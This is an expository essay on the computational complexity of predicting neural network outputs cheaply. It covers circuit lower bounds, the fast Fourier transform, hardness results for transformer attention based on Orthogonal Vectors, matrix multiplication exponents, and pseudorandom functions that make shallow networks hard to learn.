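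Arithmetic circuits, which add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits, now have stronger bounds. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that, by Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) additions and multiplications, which is more than any polynomial. The best known method takes about 2^n. At ordinary sizes this bound is also uninformative. With natural logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is about 500,000 operations for n = 1,000, fewer than the million entries of the matrix. An arithmetic circuit also has to produce the permanent as a formula that is valid for every possible entry, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to get the right bits for the inputs it receives.

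Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains why general bounds are so hard to prove. A proof that a problem has no efficient algorithm must show that every polynomial-size neural network fails on it, whatever the weights, and that every other kind of efficient program fails too. Fortnow does not expect a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by people or by AI. A commenter objected that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once looked just as hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, yet mathematicians proved it. Zamir has become a little more hopeful since the result on element distinctness, and put the chance that someone eventually settles P versus NP at perhaps 5%, up from 1%.

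### Sixty years without a better algorithm

Without a lower bound, the usual evidence that a function has no shortcut is that people have looked for one and failed. The Fourier transform is a good test of how much this evidence is worth. It splits a signal of n numbers x_0, …, x_(n−1) into n frequencies,

$$y_k=\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} x_j\,\omega^{jk},\qquad \omega=e^{-2\pi i/n}.$$

Every output of the transform depends on every input, because no coefficient is zero. Computing the transform term by term takes n² multiplications for a signal of n numbers, or about 1.1 × 10^12 when n is 2^20 (about a million).

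In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform. It computes the transform E of the numbers in even positions and the transform O of those in odd positions, each half as long, and combines them:

$$y_k=E_k+\omega^k O_k,\qquad y_{k+n/2}=E_k-\omega^k O_k .$$

Each half splits in the same way, and after log n rounds only single numbers remain. Every round computes n values, each from two earlier ones, so the total is n log n steps, or about 21 million for the same signal. The saving comes entirely from the pattern in the coefficients. Someone who saw the n² coefficients as a scrambled table of decimals would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

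The figure of n log n then stood for sixty years. Root.cz reports that OpenAI's paper of 24 November 2026 reduced it to about n√(log n) and proved a matching lower bound for linear circuits. Each gate in such a circuit takes two numbers u and v and outputs au + bv, where a and b do not depend on the signal. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, adds that the limit holds even for circuits that share calculations between several signals. For a million numbers, √(log n) is about 4.5, so the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer operations if its hidden constant were the same as the old one's.

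A theorem that Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 had seemed to support n log n. It shows that a linear circuit needs at least (n/2) log n gates if its constants never exceed 1 in absolute value. The n × n table of coefficients has a determinant of absolute value n^(n/2), and each gate can at most double the largest determinant that can be formed from the values computed so far. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover circuits with larger constants, which the new circuits must use somewhere. The bound for k-OV could turn out to be similar if threshold gates allow the search to be done with far fewer gates.

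In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch describes how he used to judge such cases. After OpenAI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2.25 in October, he would have taken about 35 days without further progress as a sign that 2.25 was optimal. It had not occurred to him that anyone would prove this. His guess would have been right, but the same rule would have failed badly before October, when the exponent had been stuck near 2.37 for over thirty years.

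A failed search is some evidence that no shortcut exists, especially if many people have tried different methods. But the Fourier transform is among the most studied calculations in computing, and a faster algorithm for it existed all along. A newly trained network has had far less scrutiny. If a team studies its weights for a few months and finds no equivalent that needs less computation, we learn mostly that the methods the team tried don't find one.

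### Can a computer settle it for one network?

No program can take any network and report its shortest description, though the following proof does not rule out a program that reports the smallest equivalent circuit. Suppose a program could find shortest descriptions. We could use it to write a second program that goes through all networks in order and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a billion bits. The second program would then describe that network in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction.

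Gregory Chaitin extended this argument to proofs. If a short program can apply a consistent set of axioms, those axioms can't prove that any particular file needs a description much longer than the program. The standard axioms of mathematics fit in a few kilobytes, so they can't prove that a given 14-gigabyte file of weights has no description of, say, one megabyte, even though nearly all files of that size have none. If someone found such a description, it would be easy to confirm.

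This problem is less serious for prediction, because it comes from programs that might run for an immense time before they print the file, or never stop. A cheap predictor has to be fast, so we can set a time limit and, in principle, try every short program. In practice there are too many to try, since there are 2^8,000,000 programs of one megabyte.

Evaluating a circuit always finishes, so the size of the smallest circuit for a function is computable. The minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is to decide, given a truth table with 2^m rows and a number s, whether some circuit of at most s gates computes the table. Donald Knuth has found the minimum size for every function of five bits, and none needs more than 12 gates. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 functions of six bits. MCSP is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on every row.

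There is good reason to think that MCSP has no fast algorithm. The 30-bit table filled by a cipher has a far smaller circuit than nearly all random tables, so an algorithm for MCSP would tell the two apart. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai pointed out in 2000 that a polynomial-time algorithm for MCSP would therefore break every pseudorandom function. But unlike satisfiability, MCSP isn't known to be among the hardest problems in NP. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that a version in which some rows of the table are blank is among them, but left the original problem open. No one can currently prove that MCSP has no fast algorithm either, since that would also prove P ≠ NP.

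Even a fast algorithm for MCSP would not help with a language model, because "fast" means polynomial in the size of the truth table, and the table for 1,000-token prompts is too long to write out. In practice we have the network itself and want a smaller one with the same outputs. Even checking for the simplest shortcut, a constant output of 0, is hard. A circuit that checks whether an assignment satisfies a formula outputs 0 on every assignment exactly when the formula has no solution, so a method that could tell whether a given circuit always outputs 0 would also solve satisfiability.

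Interpretability researchers usually look for something more modest, a small part of a network that produces a certain behaviour by itself. They also call this a circuit, but "subnetwork" avoids confusion with circuits of gates. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find subnetworks in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers and have layers that each feed only into the next. They showed that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network has a subnetwork of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network on one chosen input. Many variants of the problem stay hard when features of the network or subnetwork, such as its depth, are small, and many are also hard to approximate.

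They also found some easier problems. One is to find a subnetwork in which at least one neuron is indispensable. If the full network gives the right output and the empty one does not, then when neurons are removed one by one, in any order, some single removal must change the result. A binary search finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the remaining subnetwork can be nearly as large as the original, so it may save no work.

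These hardness results are about the worst case. Unless P = NP, no method can always find the smallest subnetwork quickly, but a heuristic may still do well on trained networks, which are not built to be difficult. A predictor that needs little compute also doesn't have to be part of the network. For example, deleting pieces of Wolfram's grid would not have led to its single-cell replacement.

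## Can a transformer's forward pass be computed faster than head by head?

A fast predictor has to use less computation than the usual forward pass, which evaluates every attention head separately. Suppose the 7-billion-weight model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Comparing positions takes about 4% of the computation for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 97% for a million tokens. For long prompts, a predictor would therefore have to avoid most of the work in the heads.

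### One head

A head turns the vector of each token into three new ones, a query q, a key k and a value v, by multiplying it with weight matrices. With N tokens, the output at position i is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_i\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{q_i\cdot k_j}},$$

where q·k multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Every query meets every key, so there are N² scores. If the vectors have m coordinates, the direct method takes about N²m multiplications.

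A single head can solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which makes a much faster method unlikely. The construction below is the one-head case of a proof in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Take the first list, 1101 and 0110, and the second list, 1010 and 1001, again. The first token holds the first vector of each list, the second token holds the second vector of each list, and both also hold the number 1. An extra token holds only zeros and the number 2. The head's weights negate each token's vector from the first list to make the query, copy its vector from the second list to make the key, and use its number as the value.

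A score is then minus the number of coordinates in which both vectors have a 1. The highest possible score is 0, which orthogonal pairs reach and which the extra token always gets. Suppose for the moment that the head averages the values of the top-scoring positions only:

| | Key 1010, value 1 | Key 1001, value 1 | Key 0000, value 2 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query from 1101 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
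| Query from 0110 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The average is 2 if a vector has no orthogonal partner and at most 1.5 if it has at least one. With t partners it is (t + 2)/(t + 1), so the exact output determines the number of partners.

Softmax attention gives some weight to every position, but larger scores make the difference negligible. If the model's weights multiply all scores by 10, the two averages become 1.99995 and 1.49999. For longer lists, a factor proportional to log N is enough. With a million tokens and a factor of 20, the combined weight of the non-orthogonal positions is at most 0.2% of the extra token's weight.

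Any method that evaluates this head can therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors by checking whether any average is below 1.75. No known method evaluates every such head in N^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and the k-OV Conjecture implies that none exists.

Yet the head's weight matrices are zero except for a few diagonals of equal numbers, and a few lines of code can generate them for any N. So even a description this short does not provide a fast predictor.

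Polynomial-time preprocessing would not help with this head either. Suppose, for example, that N^5 steps of preparation made it possible to evaluate the head in N^1.9 steps. To compare two lists of N vectors, we could cut each list into pieces of N^0.3 vectors and prepare once for that smaller size, which takes N^1.5 steps. Comparing all N^1.4 pairs of pieces, at N^0.57 steps per pair, would bring the total to about N^1.97 steps, which the conjecture rules out.

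### A third list in the weights

Solving many copies of a problem together sometimes takes less computation than solving them one by one, as when a layer processes the vectors of all tokens in a prompt as one matrix. Attention seemed to offer a similar opportunity, because a layer can add up its heads' outputs and pass on only the sum. With the matrix multiplication exponents known in March 2026, computing the sum of N products of N × N matrices took about N^3.251 operations, compared with N^3.372 for computing each product separately.

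In that month Saha and colleagues proved that attention has no such saving in general. They consider transformers with L layers of H heads and vectors of length proportional to log N, where L and H may grow like powers of N. Under the 3-OV Hypothesis, which is the k-OV Conjecture for three lists, any algorithm that evaluates all such transformers takes

$$L H N^{2-o(1)}$$

steps, even if each number in its output may be off by 1/(10N). Evaluating the heads one at a time takes LHN^(2+o(1)) steps. The best lower bound before this was about N² + LHN, which left open whether additional heads could be nearly free.

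As before, the proof puts two lists of N vectors into the prompt. It also puts a third list into the weights, with LH vectors, one for each head. The matrix that produces a head's keys has that head's vector c on its diagonal, so multiplying by it sets the key's coordinates to 0 wherever c is 0. The score is then minus the number of coordinates in which all three vectors have a 1, so it is 0 exactly when the three are orthogonal.

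For example, a head with the vector 1111 leaves the keys unchanged and outputs 2 and 1.5, as in the table. A second head, with the vector 0111, changes the keys from 1010 and 1001 to 0010 and 0001. The query from 1101 now has an orthogonal partner, because its only overlap with 1010 was in the erased coordinate. This head outputs 1.5 and 1.5.

Each head writes its average into one spare coordinate and adds nothing to the others, so every layer receives the two lists unchanged. After the last layer, the spare coordinates of the N tokens add up to 2NLH if no orthogonal triple exists, and to at most 2NLH − ½ otherwise. In the example with two heads and two tokens, the total is 6.5 instead of 8. One evaluation of the transformer therefore determines whether any of the LH × N × N triples is orthogonal.

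Saha and colleagues stated the bound assuming either the 3-OV Hypothesis or SETH. SETH turned out to be false in October 2026, so the bound now depends on the 3-OV Hypothesis alone. Chukhin notes that the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up k-OV for any k.

The bound for many heads also depends on a stronger assumption than the bound for one head. An algorithm that solved Orthogonal Vectors in N^(2−ε) steps would solve 3-OV in N^(3−ε) steps, by going through the third list one vector at a time. No one knows how to turn a fast algorithm for 3-OV into one for Orthogonal Vectors, so even if 3-OV can be solved faster, there may be no faster way to compute a single head.

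The 3-OV Hypothesis also limits what a transformer can compute. Suppose all three lists are in the prompt, and the transformer's other components take time proportional to the length of their inputs. Then a transformer that solves 3-OV needs LHm to be at least about N. If LHm were smaller, evaluating the transformer in the ordinary way, which takes about LHN²m steps, would solve 3-OV faster than the hypothesis allows.

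### Wide vectors and the Baur–Strassen theorem

When the vectors are about as long as the prompt, so that m is close to N, each head needs two products of roughly N × N matrices, one to multiply the queries by the keys to get the scores and one to multiply the resulting shares by the values. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that two N × N matrices can be multiplied in N^(ω+ε) arithmetic operations for every ε > 0. Evaluating the heads one by one therefore takes LHN^(ω+o(1)) operations.

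Saha and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of

$$L H N^{\omega-o(1)}$$

operations if ω is greater than 2. This bound needs no hardness hypothesis. It applies to circuits whose gates add, subtract, multiply and divide real numbers or compute exponentials and logarithms. All known algorithms for evaluating transformers fit this description.

The natural strategy for proving that it can't is to show that a small circuit for the transformer would give a small circuit for multiplying LH pairs of matrices. Each head can easily store one pair, but the transformer outputs only about N² numbers, while the LH separate products contain LHN².

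Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that if a circuit of s gates computes one number from many inputs, then a circuit of about 5s gates computes its derivative with respect to every input. The larger circuit works backwards through the original gates and applies the chain rule at each one, which takes only a few operations per gate. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works the same way.

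Suppose two scores are 6 and 2, and a circuit outputs only e^6 + e^2, which is about 410.8. This single number does not tell us the two scores. But if we give the circuit two extra inputs, x and y, so that it computes

$$F = e^{6+x}+e^{2+y},$$

then at x = y = 0 the derivative with respect to x is e^6 and the derivative with respect to y is e^2. Their logarithms are 6 and 2.

The proof does this for all LHN² scores by attaching an extra input to each score, adding up the transformer's outputs into one number, and taking all the derivatives. In a real head, softmax also divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the proof uses a second set of extra inputs to recover these sums and cancel them. This turns a transformer circuit of size s into a circuit of size O(s + LHN²) that outputs all LH products.

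The argument has two remaining steps. First, exponentials and logarithms cannot greatly reduce the number of operations in matrix multiplication. Each entry of a product is a quadratic function of the inputs, so we need to keep only the constant, linear and quadratic parts of what each gate computes, which takes a few ordinary operations per gate. Second, an inequality by Arnold Schönhage shows that LH independent products take LHN^(ω−o(1)) operations even when a circuit computes them together. The extra LHN² operations in the reduction are negligible only if ω is greater than 2, which nobody had proved as of March.

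### The matrix-multiplication exponent

In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can split larger matrices into quarters and apply the method recursively. Doubling N then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, which lowers the exponent of N from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Later methods reduced it to 2.371339, which *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives as the record before October 2026.

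OpenAI then lowered the upper bound to 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers, starting from formulas for multiplying polynomials. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the proof and extended it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The original proof did not construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit recursive one for matrices of whole numbers.

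The best lower bound on the exponent ω had been 2, which holds because the product has N² entries. OpenAI's November proof raised it to 9/4. As Kasanmascheff describes it, the proof starts from networks that sort a list and look for repeated neighbours. An exponent below 9/4 would allow many of these networks to be compressed into one, with shared tables and fewer wires. Repeating the compression would make the networks smaller than the paper's own lower bound for checking lists allows. The computer-checked part of the proof covers the exponent bound, which contradicts a September preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that claimed ω = 2.

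OpenAI's result meets the condition in the theorem about transformers, provided both use the same definition of ω. Saha and colleagues define ω through circuits that apply the four arithmetic operations to real numbers, may use any real constants, and are correct on every input. OpenAI's bound is about formal circuits, which treat the matrix entries as variables and must produce the product as an algebraic identity. Every circuit that Saha and colleagues allow is also a formal circuit, because two formulas built from the four operations are algebraically identical if they agree on all real inputs. OpenAI's bound holds over every field, including the real numbers.

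The definitions therefore match, and combining the two theorems gives a new conclusion. When the vectors are about as long as the prompt, any circuit of the kind described needs

$$L H N^{9/4-o(1)}$$

operations to evaluate the transformer. This is an inference from the two results, and it depends on no unproved conjecture. Evaluating each head with the new matrix algorithms reaches the same exponent, so combining the heads cannot improve on it.

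OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for matrices of every size from 2 × 2 up, although the computer-checked proof does not include it. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes at least N^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting those by constants. For N = 4,096 this is 67 million, or four times the number of entries in the product. Unlike most lower bounds, this one is informative at practical sizes. It doesn't carry over to transformers of that size, because the Baur–Strassen step alone can make a circuit five times larger, which outweighs the factor of four.

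Checking a matrix product can take less computation than computing it. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (Chen, 2026) uses the Baur–Strassen theorem to prove that a check that uses no randomness and is always right needs the same exponent as multiplication. Rūsiņš Freivalds's randomised test avoids this limit. To test whether AB = C, it picks a vector r of random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes with probability at most ½, so twenty independent tests reduce the risk to about one in a million. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the twenty tests take about 10^9 multiplications, compared with 7 × 10^10 for the textbook product. But the test needs C as an input, so it does not predict anything.

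### Heads with small entries

The hard heads need large scores, and attention can be approximated much faster when the scores are small enough. Alman and Song (2025), in *Fast RoPE Attention*, restate their 2023 result for heads whose vectors have on the order of log N coordinates. They divide each score by the number of coordinates and assume that no entry of a query, key or value exceeds some bound B in absolute value. If B grows more slowly than √(log N), an algorithm can approximate the head's output in N^(1+o(1)) steps, with an error smaller than any chosen power of 1/N.

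The method replaces the exponential with a polynomial. In the simplest case, queries and keys are single numbers. If qk is never larger than 0.1 in absolute value, then 1 + qk + (qk)²/2 differs from e^(qk) by less than 0.0002, so

$$\sum_j e^{q_i k_j}v_j\;\approx\;\sum_j v_j\;+\;q_i\sum_j k_j v_j\;+\;\frac{q_i^2}{2}\sum_j k_j^2 v_j .$$

The three sums on the right do not depend on the query, so we can compute them once and use them for every position. Three similar sums without the values give the denominator. For 1,000 tokens, this takes several thousand operations instead of a million comparisons. With more coordinates and larger scores, the polynomial needs a higher degree and many more sums. As long as B stays below the threshold, the number of sums grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N.

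The limit on B also restricts how much weight such a head can put on one position. All scores lie between −B² and B², so no position can receive more than e^(2B²)/N of the total weight. With a million tokens and B = 2, this is 0.3%. The algorithm therefore does not cover heads that put nearly all their weight on one of many positions, as some trained heads do.

Alman and Song also proved that the threshold is sharp. When B is a large enough multiple of √(log N), no algorithm can approximate every such head in N^(2−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. They derived this from SETH, so it now needs another assumption. The reduction with the extra token depends only on the conjecture about two lists, but it needs larger entries, on the order of log N when scores are divided by the number of coordinates.

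Their 2025 paper extends the fast algorithm to the common rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that scores depend on the distance between tokens. The sums then depend on distance too, and the algorithm computes them with the fast Fourier transform.

It is hard to tell from the theorem whether B is small enough in a given model for fast computation. The square root of the natural logarithm of N is about 2.6 for a thousand tokens and 3.7 for a million. The theorem describes how B grows with N, and the constants it leaves out matter more than this difference.

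### One network with fixed weights

The lower bounds for many heads apply to algorithms that take both the weights and the prompt as input and must work for every combination of the two. A predictor for one trained network only has to work for that network's weights, which its builder can study in advance.

For wide vectors, fixing the weights removes the difficulty in the proof entirely. The proof puts all the matrices to be multiplied in the weights and always uses the same prompt, essentially a list of the rows of an identity matrix. A predictor for the hard case could therefore run the network once and store the answer.

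Preprocessing also undermines the proof when the vectors are short. Suppose the prompt contains two lists of 1,000 binary vectors with 30 coordinates each, and 1,024 heads each store one vector from a third list. Before any prompt arrives, we can build a table with an entry for each of the 2^30 possible vectors x, recording whether some head's vector has no 1 in common with x. For each pair of vectors from the prompt, one from each list, we mark the coordinates where both have a 1 and look up the result. This takes a million look-ups instead of a billion comparisons, and the table fits in 134 megabytes. For longer lists whose vectors have c log N coordinates, the table has N^c entries, which is still polynomial in N.

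The table gives the answer to the yes-or-no question the proof depends on, but not the network's full output, which also depends on how many partners each vector has in each head. So we have no proof that preprocessing makes this transformer fast to evaluate, but the argument for the factor LH no longer applies. The factor N² is still necessary after polynomial preprocessing if the conjecture about two lists is true, because both lists in the one-head construction come from the prompt.

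Saha and colleagues leave several questions open. Their bound for wide vectors does not cover ordinary computers, which can manipulate individual bits and look up stored results, as the fast methods for binary matrices do. When the length of the vectors is a smaller power of N, their bound for arithmetic circuits falls short of the best known algorithms. They also ask whether faster algorithms exist for particular input distributions or for transformers with additional structure.

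Faster predictors clearly exist for some input distributions. Two lists of 1,000 random 100-bit vectors almost never contain an orthogonal pair, so a predictor for the one-head network can output 2 for each of these tokens without reading them.

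## Can a cheap predictor be learned from a network's answers?

People who use a commercial language model usually can't see its weights, but they can collect many prompts and answers and fit a predictor to them. For functions in AC0, this works in quasi-polynomial time on uniformly random inputs, because low-degree polynomials approximate these functions well. For TC0, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient method works for every function in the class.

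### The distinguishing game

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions, one for each value of a secret key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali defined it in the 1980s through a game between a referee and an observer:

1. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the referee picks a random key k and answers every input x with f_k(x). On tails, the referee answers each new input with fresh random bits, and repeats the old answer if an input comes up again.
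2. The observer knows the family, but not the key or the result of the coin flip. The observer chooses inputs one at a time and sees the answers.
3. The observer guesses whether the coin landed heads or tails.

The observer's advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{guesses heads}\mid\text{heads}]-\Pr[\text{guesses heads}\mid\text{tails}]\bigr|.$$

The family is pseudorandom if, for every polynomial-time observer and every constant c, the advantage falls below 1/n^c once the key length n is large enough. In a weak pseudorandom function, the observer gets answers only on randomly chosen inputs.

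The time limit is essential because an observer with unlimited time could try every key. Goldwasser notes in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* that many goals of modern cryptography can be met only if P ≠ NP. Constructing pseudorandom functions is one of these goals, so nobody can yet prove that such functions exist. Every result below depends on the assumption that some problem is hard.

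### The Naor–Reingold function

In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found a pseudorandom function that shallow threshold circuits can compute. It uses three public numbers: a prime p, a prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers take exactly q different values modulo p. The key is a list of n + 1 random numbers a_0, …, a_n between 1 and q − 1. For an input of n bits,

$$f_a(x_1,\dots,x_n)=g^{\,a_0\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}a_i}\bmod p .$$

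Each input bit determines whether one number from the key is included in the product in the exponent. Take p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, with the key 3, 5, 7, 4. For the input 101, the exponent is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so we can replace 60 with its remainder modulo 11, which is 5. The output is 2^5 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The eight inputs from 000 to 111 give 8, 2, 12, 13, 16, 9, 18 and 4.

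The function's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that someone who sees h, h^a and h^b modulo p can't efficiently tell h^(ab) from a random power of h. The function's outputs contain instances of this problem. In the example, the inputs 000, 100 and 010 give h = 8, h^5 = 16 and h^7 = 12, and the input 110 gives h^35 = 18. An observer who could tell 18 from a random power of h, given the other three outputs, would have solved a Diffie–Hellman problem. This is easy with 11 possible exponents, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer with 256-bit exponents. Naor and Reingold proved that telling all 2^n outputs together from random ones is as hard as solving this problem, up to a factor of about n in the advantage.

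The function is in TC0 because evaluating it takes only two long products and two remainders. One product multiplies the selected numbers from the key. The other computes the power of g by multiplying entries from a stored list of g, g^2, g^4, g^8 and so on. For the exponent 5, which is 101 in binary, it multiplies g by g^4.

Multiplying n numbers one after another requires depth that grows with n. The constant-depth method, which goes back to work by Beame, Cook and Hoover in 1986, replaces the product with sums. It works modulo many small primes and then reconstructs the result from the remainders. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3. The factors 3, 5 and 4 are 3^1, 3^5 and 3^4, so their product is 3^10. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so this equals 3^4, which is 4 modulo 7. Multiplying the factors directly gives 60, which also leaves remainder 4. Small lookup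 tables can supply the exponents, and threshold gates can add them.

London and Kanade showed that padded transformers compute all of TC0, so transformers can compute this function in one forward pass if their input has enough padding. The key could be in a part of the prompt that the user doesn't see, such as the operator's instructions.

### Why a learner would break the assumption

Suppose f_k has one output bit, and a learning method can use examples of f_k to build a predictor that is right on 51% of new inputs. An observer could use this method to win the game. The observer collects examples from the referee, runs the method on them, and tests the resulting predictor on 40,000 new inputs. If the referee's answers are random bits, no predictor can do better than chance, so this one will get about 20,000 right, give or take 100. If the answers come from f_k, it will get about 20,400 right.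 An observer who guesses "heads" whenever the score exceeds 20,200 is right about 98% of the time.

The observer runs the predictor without looking inside it, so the predictor could be a polynomial, a neural network, a decision tree or a program of some unknown kind, as long as it runs in polynomial time. Servedio explains that the usual definition of efficient learning already includes this condition, since a hypothesis that took too long to evaluate would be useless.

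A brute-force learner can query nearly all 2^n inputs and guess the rest. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) shows that if some method learned every polynomial-size TC0 circuit slightly faster than this, even with accuracy only slightly above chance, then another method would learn them all to high accuracy in 2^(n^ε) steps, for every ε > 0. Naor and Reingold built a pseudorandom function in TC0 based on the hardness of factoring, so such a learner would lead to a factoring method far faster than any known one.

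Learning a pseudorandom function from examples fails because no known method extracts the key in a reasonable time, even though a modest number of examples usually determines the key and therefore every other output. A random table, by contrast, can't be learned because its rows are unrelated.

Whether a predictor can be learned still depends on the input distribution. If most inputs come from a short list, a learner can memorise the answers. A pseudorandom function is unpredictable on any distribution that a fast program can sample from and that rarely repeats an input, but a weak pseudorandom function is guaranteed to be unpredictable only on uniformly random inputs.

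### Rounding instead of noise

A large quantum computer could break the Naor–Reingold function, because Shor's 1994 algorithm solves both factoring and the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies Diffie–Hellman, in polynomial time. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) constructs a weak pseudorandom function in TC0 from lattice problems, for which no comparable quantum algorithm is known.

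The secret is a list of N numbers modulo a prime q. Each example consists of a random list of N numbers and an answer, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products modulo q. As with parity, slightly more than N examples are enough to solve for the secret. Learning with errors (LWE) makes this hard by adding a small random error to every answer. Solving the equations requires combining many of them, and the errors add up until they hide the answer. But adding new noise each time means that the same input can get different answers, so the rule isn't a function. In 2012 Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen proposed rounding the answers instead, which also hides information but always gives the same output for the same input.

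Qian's version rounds a whole block of answers together. An input is a table with d rows of N numbers, and its output takes four steps:

1. Multiply each row by the secret, modulo q, to get d measurements.
2. Combine the measurements into d new numbers by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern.
3. Divide each new number by q and round down.
4. Add up the results, modulo q.

For example, let q = 3, the secret be (1, 2), and the rows be (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The measurements are 0, 2 and 2. The pattern for three rows is "first plus third", "second minus first plus third" and "third minus second", which gives 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by 3 and rounding down gives 0, 1 and 0, so the output is 1.

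These three combinations always add up to three times the third measurement. Without rounding, the output would therefore be the third measurement, here 2, and anyone could solve for the secret. Rounding throws away the remainders 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 3 and so lower the output by 1. This correction depends non-linearly on all the measurements and has the same effect as noise, although it is not random.

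Qian proves that any method for telling these outputs from random numbers, when the function's keys are random, would give a quantum algorithm for hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is to estimate the distance between the two closest points in a lattice. The algorithm would work on every lattice, including the hardest ones.

The main difficulty in the proof is turning LWE's random errors into deterministic outputs. Every block of d values splits in exactly one way into a block with output 0 and a shift that sets the output. An error spread evenly over the blocks with output 0 would therefore add no randomness to the output. But LWE errors follow a bell curve, and an attacker can't see them. Qian applies random maps, chosen without knowledge of the errors, that spread the errors almost evenly over the blocks with output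 0. The maps appear only in the proof, so evaluating the function doesn't require them.

Earlier functions based on rounding were also in TC0. But when q was only polynomially large, their proofs required fixing the maximum number of examples in advance, whereas Qian's function stays secure for any polynomial number of examples. However, for a secret of 100 numbers, each input would need about 10^326 rows. Qian expects a finer analysis to reduce this, but the current theorem is a result about the circuit class and doesn't apply to any network one could build.

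### Hardness for shallow networks

Qian shows that a ReLU network, which is much simpler than a transformer, can compute the same function up to a rescaling of the outputs. The network has polynomial size and two hidden layers, and its inputs are drawn from a finite grid. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units can make the exact steps on whole numbers that rounding requires. For example, ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5) is 0 for every whole number x up to 4 and 1 from 5 onwards.

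Under the lattice assumption, no efficient learner, even a quantum one, can learn all networks of this kind from random examples. This holds even though the examples contain no errors and the learner may output any predictor that runs in polynomial time. An efficient learner would contradict the assumption if it reached a mean squared error of 1/100 with probability two-thirds on every such network.

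This result belongs to a line of work that Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant began in the late 1980s, when they used cryptography to prove hardness for learners that may output any kind of hypothesis. Kharitonov extended the approach to uniformly random inputs in the 1990s. Daniely and Vardi (2021) proved that shallow ReLU networks are hard to learn on normally distributed inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators are secure. These generators stretch a short random seed into a longer string in which each bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. A year later, Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka used the learning with rounding problem to prove hardness for networks with two hidden layers and error-free examples. Qian adds a proof of hardness based on worst-case problems on general lattices, for exactly uniform inputs.

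### Do the assumptions still hold?

Since satisfiability hypotheses that had stood for decades fell in October 2026, these assumptions need checking too.

Rumours about factoring circulated in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them partly to a blog comment by Scott Aaronson, who had heard that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He later struck the comment out, and neither company has published such an algorithm. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) adds that the factoring results Google published on 25 November are subexponential, meaning faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) describes the best classical methods known in October as superpolynomial.

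Diffie–Hellman drew less direct comment. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* says the four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November do not affect elliptic-curve cryptography. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the discrete logarithm problem, as the original Diffie–Hellman does, but in a different kind of group.

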